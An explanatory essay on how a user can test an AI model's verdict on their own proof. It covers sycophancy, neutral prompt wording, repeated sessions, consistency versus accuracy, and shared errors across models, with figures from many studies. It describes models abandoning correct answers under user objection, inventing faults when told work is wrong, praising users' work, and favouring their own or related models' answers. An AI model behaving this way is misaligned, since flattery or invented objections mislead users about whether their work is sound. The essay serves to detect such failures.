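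Small details of the follow-up message can also affect the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, moved an instruction about the answer's format from the user's objection to the original question. This reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave up a correct answer from 54.7% of cases to 42.8%, while Qwen3-4B showed no meaningful change. A user can avoid both versions of the objection by asking a question that contains no opinion and using the first reply.

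### Searching as a fact-checker or a believer

If the fresh model can search the web, the wording might also affect which sources it finds. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine. They put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six prompts, three from a user who wanted to verify it and three from one who believed it. They rated the websites the assistants cited.

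| Assistant | Unreliable sources, fact-checker | Unreliable sources, believer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.81% | 2.73% |
| GPT-5 | 1.87% | 2.20% |
| Perplexity | 0.76% | 0.63% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.03% | 1.10% |

The margins of error overlap in every row, so the believer's wording had at most a small effect on the quality of the sources. The study didn't measure whether the assistants called the claims true, so an assistant could have cited the same good websites to both users and still been gentler with the believer. Fact-checkers had written about all of these claims, while a search about an unpublished theorem may find nothing directly relevant.

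### Prompts that ask for faults

Many users respond to a model's flattery by telling it to criticize the work harshly. But if a user writes "This proof is wrong" about a sound proof, a model that tends to agree with users may invent an error to support the claim. Anthropic also warns that reviewers told to find gaps usually report some.

The quantity to measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound works in which the model reports a serious error. For a critical prompt, the relevant figure is the increase over a neutral one:

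$$P(\text{error reported} \mid \text{sound}, q_{\text{critical}}) - P(\text{error reported} \mid \text{sound}, q_{\text{neutral}}).$$

None of the experiments described here measured the effect of wording. In Song's experiment, most of the reported problems matched no planted error. But every work contained errors, and Song didn't compare a neutral prompt with a hostile one, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

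Shapira and colleagues provide indirect evidence by testing prompts that warned models against deferring to the user. In half of the test questions, the model had initially been wrong and the user or another source suggested the right answer. The warnings made models follow both the user and reliable sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). This suggests that the models became less willing to accept suggestions in general, rather than better at judging which to accept. Even without a warning, models that followed the user less also followed credible sources less. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

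This experiment measured changes of answer, so it doesn't show how often a harsh prompt makes a model invent faults. It does suggest that "be brutally honest" might make a model dismiss good arguments as well as bad ones.

If the model invents a fault, the user may abandon a correct lemma or change it into a false one. Asking for evidence with each objection limits the damage. For example, an objection to step four should include a counterexample or identify the missing argument, so that the user can check it. The user can also try the critical prompt on a proof known to be sound, preferably an obscure one that the model won't recognize. If the model reports fatal errors there too, its objections to the user's proof deserve less weight.

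### The LessWrong prompt and the dispute over it

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* provides a set prompt meant to avoid encouraging either praise or hostility. The user gives it to a leading model that they haven't discussed the work with, ideally from a new account. The prompt calls the work "the attached project" and doesn't say whose it is. It asks the questions about validity, novelty and mathematics mentioned earlier, and also asks for a 200-word summary and an email to the author. The model also has to keep considering several hypotheses about the project and give each a probability as it goes.

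The prompt isn't perfectly neutral. It states that many people do interesting research with AI and that others "have been fooled into believing" they do, then asks which applies here. Mentioning both possibilities is fairer than stating either alone, but it still introduces the idea of delusion, which the model might not have raised otherwise. The post doesn't report how often the prompt produces false alarms about sound work.

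A careful prompt also can't make up for a sycophantic model. In a later comment, eggsyntax planned to drop Gemini from the recommended models because it was "too willing to drop into sycophantic mode even with the prompt". The post's September 2025 recommendations then listed only GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1. Those models and the judgement on Gemini are now out of date, so someone using the prompt today could test a candidate model on a few proofs with known flaws before relying on it to check their own.

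The main dispute in the comments was over eggsyntax's advice to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. One commenter wanted people to engage with the model's arguments instead, since a model may misunderstand complicated work, in which case its criticism shows where to explain the idea better, not that the idea is doomed. eggsyntax compared the commitment to planning an experiment, where it's "no good" to change your mind about what a result means after seeing it. The commenter replied that a lot of science advances that way, when researchers get a surprising result and try to explain it.

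eggsyntax also appealed to a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. If $H$ is the hypothesis that the proof is valid, and $+$ and $-$ stand for a favourable and an unfavourable verdict, then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid +)\,P(+) + P(H \mid -)\,P(-).$$

Suppose the user is 60% confident in the proof, thinks the two verdicts are equally likely, and would become 80% confident after a favourable one. An unfavourable verdict should then lower their confidence to 40%, because the average of the two outcomes must equal their current 60%. A user who would gain confidence from a favourable verdict but dismiss an unfavourable one is breaking this rule. Writing down both reactions in advance makes the inconsistency easy to see.

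The two sides may have had different people in mind, as eggsyntax suggested. eggsyntax was thinking of posts that add together quantities in different units, where the whole project is flawed and fixing individual details would only prolong it. The commenter was thinking of someone whose unusual idea might be right. For a proof, the two positions are easy to combine, since the user can commit to how they'll respond to an objection without committing to believe the model. They might write, "If the model names a step that fails, I won't tell anyone the theorem is proved until someone has settled that step." They then have to engage with the objection and can't dismiss it just because it's unwelcome.

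The same commenter made a more useful suggestion for checking originality, to ask for prior art instead of asking "Is this novel?" In the commenter's experience, models readily call an idea novel but tend not to say that a search found nothing, so a report of finding nothing would be better evidence of novelty than a yes. This is one person's impression, but asking for prior art has another advantage, because the user can read any paper the search finds.

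The commenter also objected that a result can be valid and new without anyone caring about it, and proposed asking which field's researchers consider the problem worth solving. eggsyntax thought importance was too subjective to include in the prompt. But the first model called the user's proof "publishable", and journals judge importance, so someone checking that claim needs to ask about importance separately.

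### Designing the question

The user should refer to the attached document by a neutral phrase such as "the attached proof". "My proof", "our proof" and "a proof another AI wrote" give the model something besides the mathematics to react to, and the labelling experiments showed that naming another AI can lower a rating. The question should also leave out the first model's score and any hope or doubt about the result.

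The rubric should be the same every time, including the order of the questions and the format of the answer. If the user rewords it after a disappointing reply and the verdict improves, they can't tell whether the new wording caused the change. In a rubric for the proof, the user could ask whether each step follows, whether the cited theorems apply, whether the conclusion matches the original problem, and what earlier work contains the result.

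For an overall judgement, the user can ask opposite questions in separate sessions, such as "Is this proof valid?" in one and "Does this proof contain an error that makes it invalid?" in the other. A consistent model will say yes to only one. Parikh used the same idea when asking about both names for the cat.

With several sessions of each, the user can estimate how far the answers lean towards yes. Let $a$ be the share of yes answers to the first question and $b$ the share to the second. If the wording adds the same amount $\delta$ to both, and $p$ is how often the model would call the proof valid without that tilt, then $a = p + \delta$ and $b = (1-p) + \delta$, so

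$$p = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{a+b-1}{2}.$$

If 8 of 10 sessions call the proof valid and 6 of 10 say that it contains a fatal error, then $p$ is 0.6 and $\delta$ is 0.2. The value of $p$ describes the model's answers, not the probability that the proof is valid. The calculation fails if the two wordings shift the answers by different amounts, and Parikh gives the same warning about biases that change with the wording.

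Finally, the user has to decide on the number of sessions in advance and keep every result. Suppose a model accepts a certain flawed proof in 20% of new sessions. If the user asks $k$ times and stops at the first approval, the chance of getting one is

$$1 - (1-0.2)^k,$$

which is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten. Neither the proof nor the model has changed, but the user now has a favourable cold evaluation to show people. Trying different wordings or different companies' models until one approves has a similar effect. So does repeating a hostile prompt until it produces an objection to a rival's proof. If five sessions gave one approval and four rejections, the user should report all five, along with the exact question.

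## What it shows when the same model repeats its verdict

Suppose the user leaves out the conversation, asks a neutral question and keeps every result, and all five sessions approve the proof, as the model did in the old chat. This looks like five confirmations.

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy shows the problem. Someone who steps on it five times gets the same number five times, and the number is wrong every time. Carrying the scale into another room, which is roughly what a new session does, changes nothing. The scale has reliability, because it gives the same result for the same thing, but it lacks validity, because the result isn't right. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, apply this distinction to language models that mark physics work. They point out that a marker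 can be highly consistent and still disagree systematically with the marks it should match. (Usage varies. The title of *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" for something closer to agreement with human ratings.)

A model can score consistently and still be consistently too harsh or too generous. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Nine models met a common threshold for consistency with one score per essay, and the other three needed two. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points lower than the human markers on average, and Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points higher. Averaging many scores from Claude would give a steadier number, but it would still average 189 points below the human markers' scores.

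A model's errors are also harder to repair than the scale's, which disappear once you subtract two kilograms. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each model's average offset, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. (The human scores came from essay-correction websites and contain errors of their own.)

### What changes between sessions

A model generates its verdict one token at a time rather than looking up a stored one. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. An early pick can affect everything that follows. If the model happens to begin with step four of the work it's judging, it may find a gap there that it misses in another session.

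A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero it should always pick the most likely one, so repeating a prompt should give identical answers. In practice the answers can still differ, because a company's servers process many requests together, which can slightly alter the calculation.

The weights, though, are the same in every session with the same version of a model. More cold evaluations therefore give a better estimate of $P_m(v \mid w, q)$, but they can't show whether the model's most likely verdict is true.

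### The argument from repetition

Written out in steps, the user's reasoning might go like this:

1. The new sessions contain nothing from the old conversation.
2. The model calls the proof valid in all of them.
3. So the verdict depends neither on the old conversation nor on a lucky draw.
4. A verdict that depends on neither must come from the quality of the proof.
5. So the proof is valid.

The user can check the first premise in the memory settings, and the second is an observation. The third follows, with two qualifications. A model that accepts the proof half the time would approve it in all five sessions about 3% of the time. Also, the approvals show only that the model can reach its verdict without the conversation, so the old chat may still have raised the rating from 7 to 9.

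The fourth premise is false, because a repeated verdict can also come from the weights. Suppose the lemma is false but closely resembles a famous true one, and the model confuses the two in every session. Removing the conversation can't fix this, since the conversation didn't cause it. The question is also the same each time, and its wording may push every answer towards yes. (Pairs of contradictory claims, which the next section covers, can expose a model that agrees with everything.)

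To find out how often models repeat a mistake, researchers need questions with known answers.

### Ding's audit

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate computer science course collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They collected 50 answers to each question in each setup. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

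For each set of 50 answers, Ding calculated the consistency

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{50},$$

where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of answers that match the most common one. If 40 of the 50 answers are B, then $C$ is 0.8. Ding then checked whether the most common answer was right. More consistent answers were more often right in all twelve groups of results, but the rank correlation between consistency and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59. (A value of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.)

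The results on GPQA show how misleading agreement can be. An entry in this table is one participant's 50 answers to one question.

| Model | Most common answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with itself most often but was right less often than GPT-4.1 mini. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all entries, and counting only the high-agreement entries lowered the error rate by just four percentage points. The same figures imply that about 65% of its low-agreement answers were wrong, so low agreement still gave some warning of error.

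On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a consistent wrong answer to every participant who asked. One badly worded prompt can't explain these errors, because the participants wrote their own prompts and several often tested the same question. Some of the errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since Ding found that a minority of the questions looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options. Ding had GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answer each of 48 GPQA questions 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, although the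 margins of error overlap with so few questions.

Asking 50 times in the original order could not have revealed this, because the favoured letters would have stood for the same answers each time. The user with the proof can run a similar test by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two independent lemmas or the names of the variables.

Ding also tested three Claude models, collecting ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, was right more often overall (63% against 58%), and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding calls this check exploratory because it used few samples, without control over the temperature.

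The GPT-4.1 models are old and don't reason at length before answering. The participants also didn't record the exact versions they used, although Ding found the same overconfidence in a small rerun with recorded versions. Current models get far more of these questions right, so the 48% doesn't apply to them.

### Two ways to read the error rate

Consistent errors also occur in newer models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They asked each question in several variants, for instance with the options reordered or the text translated, and measured how consistent the answers were, counting a score of at least 0.8 as high.

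| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 |

Only 6% of the high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others, so an answer the model repeats is more likely to be right. But 60% of all the wrong answers had high consistency, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Discarding every low-consistency answer would remove 40% of the errors, but it would also remove 1,577 right answers and leave the errors that look most trustworthy.

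The difference between 6% here and 48% in Ding's audit is probably mostly due to Ding's questions being harder. The models in the finance study were right 91% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right on less than half of the GPQA entries. A repeated verdict is therefore stronger evidence on questions the model usually gets right, but the user doesn't know how often the model is right about new theorems.

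### When a vote helps

Developers often ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. It can raise accuracy even when most of the individual answers are wrong. Suppose a model does a calculation eight times and gets it right three times. The right answer wins the vote if the five wrong answers are all different, but loses 5 to 3 if they are all the same.

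Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this clustering with a collision index:

$$\text{collision} = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ is how many of them are $a$. The index is the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. It is 0 for five different wrong answers and 1 for five identical ones.

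Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, on five benchmarks, with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. On 500 competition mathematics problems, for example, the larger model's index rose from 0.30 to 0.49. So when a reasoning model is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong in the same way twice. But reasoning also made errors less frequent, and the share of problems on which Qwen3 got fewer than half of its eight answers right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

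These two effects roughly cancelled out. On the same mathematics problems, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both the reasoning models in the study and the others. Voting can also do harm on hard questions. Althoubi cites a study of two small models in which voting made the right answer less likely on 57% of the GPQA Diamond problems for one model and 66% for the other.

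When a model can only call a proof "valid" or "not valid", all its wrong answers about that proof are identical, so a majority vote across sessions makes the model's more likely answer even more likely to win. If each session is right with probability 0.6, the majority of 11 sessions is right 75% of the time, but with probability 0.4 it is right only 25% of the time. The user can't tell from the votes which case applies.

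When sessions object to particular steps, they can differ over which step is wrong. If five sessions all object to step four, they have found either a real gap or something this model reliably mistakes for one. If each objects to a different step, they may be inventing faults.

Low consistency is a useful warning of error in most of these studies. In the finance study, the odds of an error were about eight times higher when consistency was low. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement as a signal of correctness, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal fails on errors that the model always repeats. Althoubi describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which a detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for consistent ones.

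Stopping once the answers agree can also save money. In Ding's simulation, this rule needed 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors, because further samples would mostly have repeated the same answer, right or wrong.

### Scores that move when the work doesn't

The physics marking study shows that models repeat a judgement less consistently when it is partly a matter of taste, such as "publishable, 9 out of 10", than when it concerns an exam question, which has one right answer.

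Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark the same work several times at temperature zero. It gave the same mark in all five runs to 89% of answers to structured physics questions, which were mostly worth one or two marks. It also marked 60 essay scripts six times, each containing five essays worth 20 marks each. No script got the same total every time. The standard deviation of a script's total averaged 3.4 marks out of 100, and some totals varied by as much as 15 marks.

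Suppose a script gets 62 on Monday. The student rewrites the conclusion, submits it again on Tuesday and gets 66. If a single total has a standard deviation of $s = 3.4$, the difference between two totals for an unchanged script has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{2} \approx 4.8.$$

A change of at least four marks, up or down, would then happen about 40% of the time even with no rewriting, so the student has no good reason to think the new conclusion raised the mark. Marking each version six times and comparing the averages would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2 marks. A user who revises the proof and sees its rating rise from 6 to 7 has the same problem.

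The model was much more consistent about the order of the scripts. Its rankings from different runs had a correlation of 0.82, but their correlation with the human ranking averaged only 0.15. More runs would have made the model's ranking more stable without bringing it closer to the human one. The low correlation with the human ranking doesn't prove the model wrong, because the human markers hardly agreed with one another either (0.05). Without a dependable ranking for comparison, we can't tell how valid the model's ranking is.

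Other studies found a similar range of stability. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 judge models at temperature zero agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time over five runs. In *ListQA* (2026), a model that scored lists of facts gave 86–90% of them the same score all five times. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3 judged general chat replies the same way in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. When it rated summaries, its scores were consistent for coherence but not for fluency.

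The closest match to the user's 9 out of 10 is in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026). Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, rate the abstracts of 11,513 conference submissions from 1 to 10, three times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.417, so only about 42% of the variation in single ratings reflected stable differences between papers.

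This is partly because the model used so little of the scale. In a smaller sample, 97% of its ratings fell between 6 and 8, so a change of one point could move a paper past many others. Those ratings also averaged 2.1 points higher than the human reviewers'. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce the random variation but not the inflation.

Current models are steadier, though not uniformly. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded 52 research papers written by AI agents, four times per paper, using detailed rubrics that scientists had edited. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of the papers, and Claude to 57.7%. But on the individual questions about each paper's research, Claude was more consistent (95% against 90%).

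The overall grade is less stable because a paper has to pass every relevant question, so one changed answer can change the grade. The same applies to a proof: if the finding for each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of staying the same, all 20 will stay the same only 36% of the time. The overall verdict can therefore still change under a step-by-step rubric, but the user can see which step changed it.

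A model's verdicts change most often on close calls. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then repeated the exercise unchanged at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. It changed on 43.4% of the prompts scored as exact ties in a separate run, and on only about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. So if two sessions disagree about the proof, it may be a borderline case for the model.

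Yorke's results also show that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily better. When GPT-4.1 had to give its verdict without reasoning and with shorter instructions, only 5.6% of the outcomes changed on a rerun, but it called 43.5% of the comparisons ties, up from 18.5%.

### When the model disagrees with itself

Suppose three sessions call the proof valid and two object, or the user gets a score of 8 one week and 4 the next. The difference may be due to chance, but it may also arise because one session had access to a stored memory or the user worded the question differently. The document may also lack a definition, so that some sessions guess the intended meaning and others object.

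The company may also have replaced the model. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000 on average. A user who didn't notice the update might conclude that the work had got worse.

Different sets of repeated runs can separate these explanations. Each comparison changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

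| Possible cause | Runs to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The same document and question in several new sessions | The verdicts vary although nothing changed |
| Context | Several runs with the memory or old conversation, several without | The verdicts differ between the two groups |
| Wording | Several sessions with each of two fixed questions | The verdicts differ between the two questions |
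| Missing information | Several sessions with the original document, several with the definition added | The objection mostly disappears from the second group |
| A new model version | Proofs that the user scored earlier, submitted again | Their scores have moved too |

The unchanged repeats come first, because every other comparison needs them. Yorke gives a way to use them. Let $D_{AB}$ be how often a run with question A disagrees with a run with question B, and let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ be how often two runs with the same question disagree. The disagreement that chance doesn't explain is

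$$D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2}.$$

When Yorke replaced the original judging criteria with ones that put accuracy first, 26.9% of the outcomes changed. Rerunning the judging with nothing changed also altered 21.2% of the outcomes under the old criteria and 19.3% under the new ones. The switch therefore changed only 6.7 points more than the average rerun, and about three quarters of its apparent effect would have occurred anyway.

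For a yes-or-no verdict on a single proof, the formula has a simple meaning. If the model accepts the proof with probability $p_A$ under one question and $p_B$ under the other, then $D_{AB} = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$, $D_{AA} = 2p_A(1-p_A)$ and $D_{BB} = 2p_B(1-p_B)$. The excess works out to

$$(p_A - p_B)^2.$$

If the acceptance rates are 80% and 50%, one session of each kind would disagree half the time. Two sessions of the same kind would disagree 41% of the time on average, so the excess is only 9 percentage points. A single disagreement is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of the wording. It is easier to run several sessions of each kind and compare the two acceptance rates directly.

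With so few sessions, a difference between the two questions can still be due to chance. Suppose the first question gets five approvals out of five and the second gets two out of five. If the wording had no effect, seven approvals spread at random over the ten sessions would split this unevenly one time in six. With six approvals, a split of five to one would happen about one time in 21.

Closer calls need more runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, now old, compared the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. Many pairs got the same verdict nearly every time, but for one pair 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run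 majority, and 15 for the least stable pairs. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, an effect that can't be detected by repeating the first prompt.

To test the effect of context, the user also has to repeat the question with the old conversation in place, as the researchers did in the meeting-scheduling experiment. The user can do this by regenerating the first model's reply several times, since sending the question again would change the history. To rule out a model update, the user should run everything on the same day, as Yorke did in the main experiment.

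If the sessions still disagree, the user should read the objections before counting the votes. When four sessions approve the proof and one gives a counterexample to the lemma, the user can check the counterexample by hand. If it holds, the lemma is false, however many sessions approved the proof.

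## What agreement between different models shows

Suppose the user now gives the proof to another company's model, again in a new session with a neutral question, and it also calls the proof valid. The second model could have exposed an error specific to the first, but the two may share a flaw that makes both accept an invalid proof. Similarly, a second bathroom scale from another manufacturer could reveal that the first reads two kilograms too heavy, but not if both manufacturers calibrated their scales with the same faulty weight.

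A different model has different weights, so it can catch an error that the first model makes in every session. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after the researchers adjusted for lenient checkers and for models whose mistakes were especially convincing. An and colleagues found the same problem with proofs, where a model in a separate call still missed subtle flaws in its own work.

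Song's planted errors show the benefit and the limit of adding a second model. In the first run, a fresh review by Claude matched 56 of the 150 errors and one by GPT-5.4 matched 64, including 29 that Claude had missed. Both models missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only about 54. Mistakes that two evaluators make on the same items more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors.

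### Why different models make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common in textbooks or on the web can end up in all the models. They can also share gaps, such as the outdated view of the Unique Games Conjecture described earlier. Companies also use similar training methods. If several of them train on people's ratings of replies, their models may learn the same habit of praising the user's work.

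Some questions also have a wrong answer that looks right. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without web access 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time.

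The models failed together on the hardest questions for several reasons. One question depended on a 2024 court ruling too recent for their training data. In others, the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", and the models picked a plausible specific option instead. A few questions were unfair, such as those about a document the models hadn't received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Shared errors in a benchmark can therefore come from the test as well as the models. For the user with the proof, a false lemma that resembles a famous true one would be an attractive wrong answer.

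Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
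| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be because better models have stopped making the easy, scattered mistakes, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. These leaderboards contain older models, but the trend suggests that progress won't automatically make models more independent. In a small exploratory check, Ding also found some confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared.

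Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Unforeseeable events also raise the correlation, because they make all the forecasters wrong in the same direction even when their reasoning has no shared flaw.

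### How often two models accept the same false claim

The rate of false agreement depends on how often each evaluator accepts a false claim and on how strongly their mistakes are correlated.

Consider only false claims, such as "this proof is valid" when the proof has a fatal gap. Let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second model. The models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both accept at the rate $FA$. The covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the rate at which both accept minus the rate that independence would give, or $FA - p_1p_2$. The correlation $r$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Solving for $FA$ gives

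$$FA = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If both models accept 20% of false claims, the first term is 0.04 and each square root is 0.4, so $FA = 0.04 + 0.16r$.

| Correlation $r$ | Each model accepts 20% of false claims | Each model accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead, from 20% to 10%, reduces it to 4.2%. Correlation accounts for a larger share of false agreement when the models are more accurate. At $r = 0.36$, false agreement is about two and a half times the independent rate if each model accepts 20% of false claims, and more than four times the independent rate if each accepts 10%.

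If the user's proof is invalid and the first model has already accepted it, the chance that the second model accepts it too is $FA/p_1$. When both models have error rates of 20%, that chance is 20% if their errors are independent, 41% if the correlation is 0.26, and 49% if it is 0.36. If the first model makes the error every time, it will accept the proof again in a new session. Using a different model can therefore provide a real test, but a much weaker one than using an independent judge with the same error rate.

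### Pairing models from different families

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026). They tested 15 open models from five families (groups of related models, usually from one company) on five datasets of true and false claims, from one-line facts about cities to statements about film reviews. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answer to every claim. They also trained a probe for each model, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

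With text answers, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims on average, largely because they answered yes too readily. When the researchers adjusted the text answers to match the probes' rate of yes answers, the figure fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers.

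Gorbett and colleagues used the probes to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one kind of probe, the correlation was lower for pairs from different families (0.26, against 0.36 within a family), but false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another kind, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35 against 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%). These differences are small compared with the range for individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Whether two models come from the same family is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will accept the same false claim.

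These results may not apply directly to a user checking a proof. The models gave single-word answers without reasoning first, and none of the datasets contained proofs. No model had written the claims either, whereas the user's first model suggested the lemma.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check solutions that other models had written, and found a clearer benefit from changing families. Their study covered 37 open models and nine kinds of problem. They measured how much a checker helps with

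$$\text{gain} = P(\text{solution right} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{solution right}).$$

If 60% of a model's solutions are right, and 75% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked those of other models in the same family, and largest when they checked those of models from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the ones they were checking. As models got better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

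The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the difference in their results. In Lu and colleagues' study, a solution could contain the same reasoning the checker would have used, so switching to a less similar model removed some of the overlap. The claims in Gorbett and colleagues' study had no such connection to either model. The user's proof is closer to the solutions in Lu and colleagues' study, which is a reason to choose a checker from another model family. That study also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, but its mathematics problems had short final answers to compare with a key, which a new proof lacks.

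A related model can also favour its family's work without having written it. *Who Judges Matters* compared judges from four open families, none of which scored their own output. Qwen's answers were good, which made the Qwen judge look very biased in a simple comparison. The researchers therefore compared how much support different judges gave to answers from the same family. Judges gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. They also found their family's text easier to predict, which was associated with much of the preference. An older or smaller version of the first model is therefore a poor choice for a second opinion on the lemma.

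### The contradiction test

Two models might agree only because both tend to say yes. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some of these cases without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its complement, which is true exactly when the first claim is false, and each model judges the two separately. For example, they pair the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share an error.

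The rate at which both models accept both claims in a pair is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, and the test detects 6% without an answer key.

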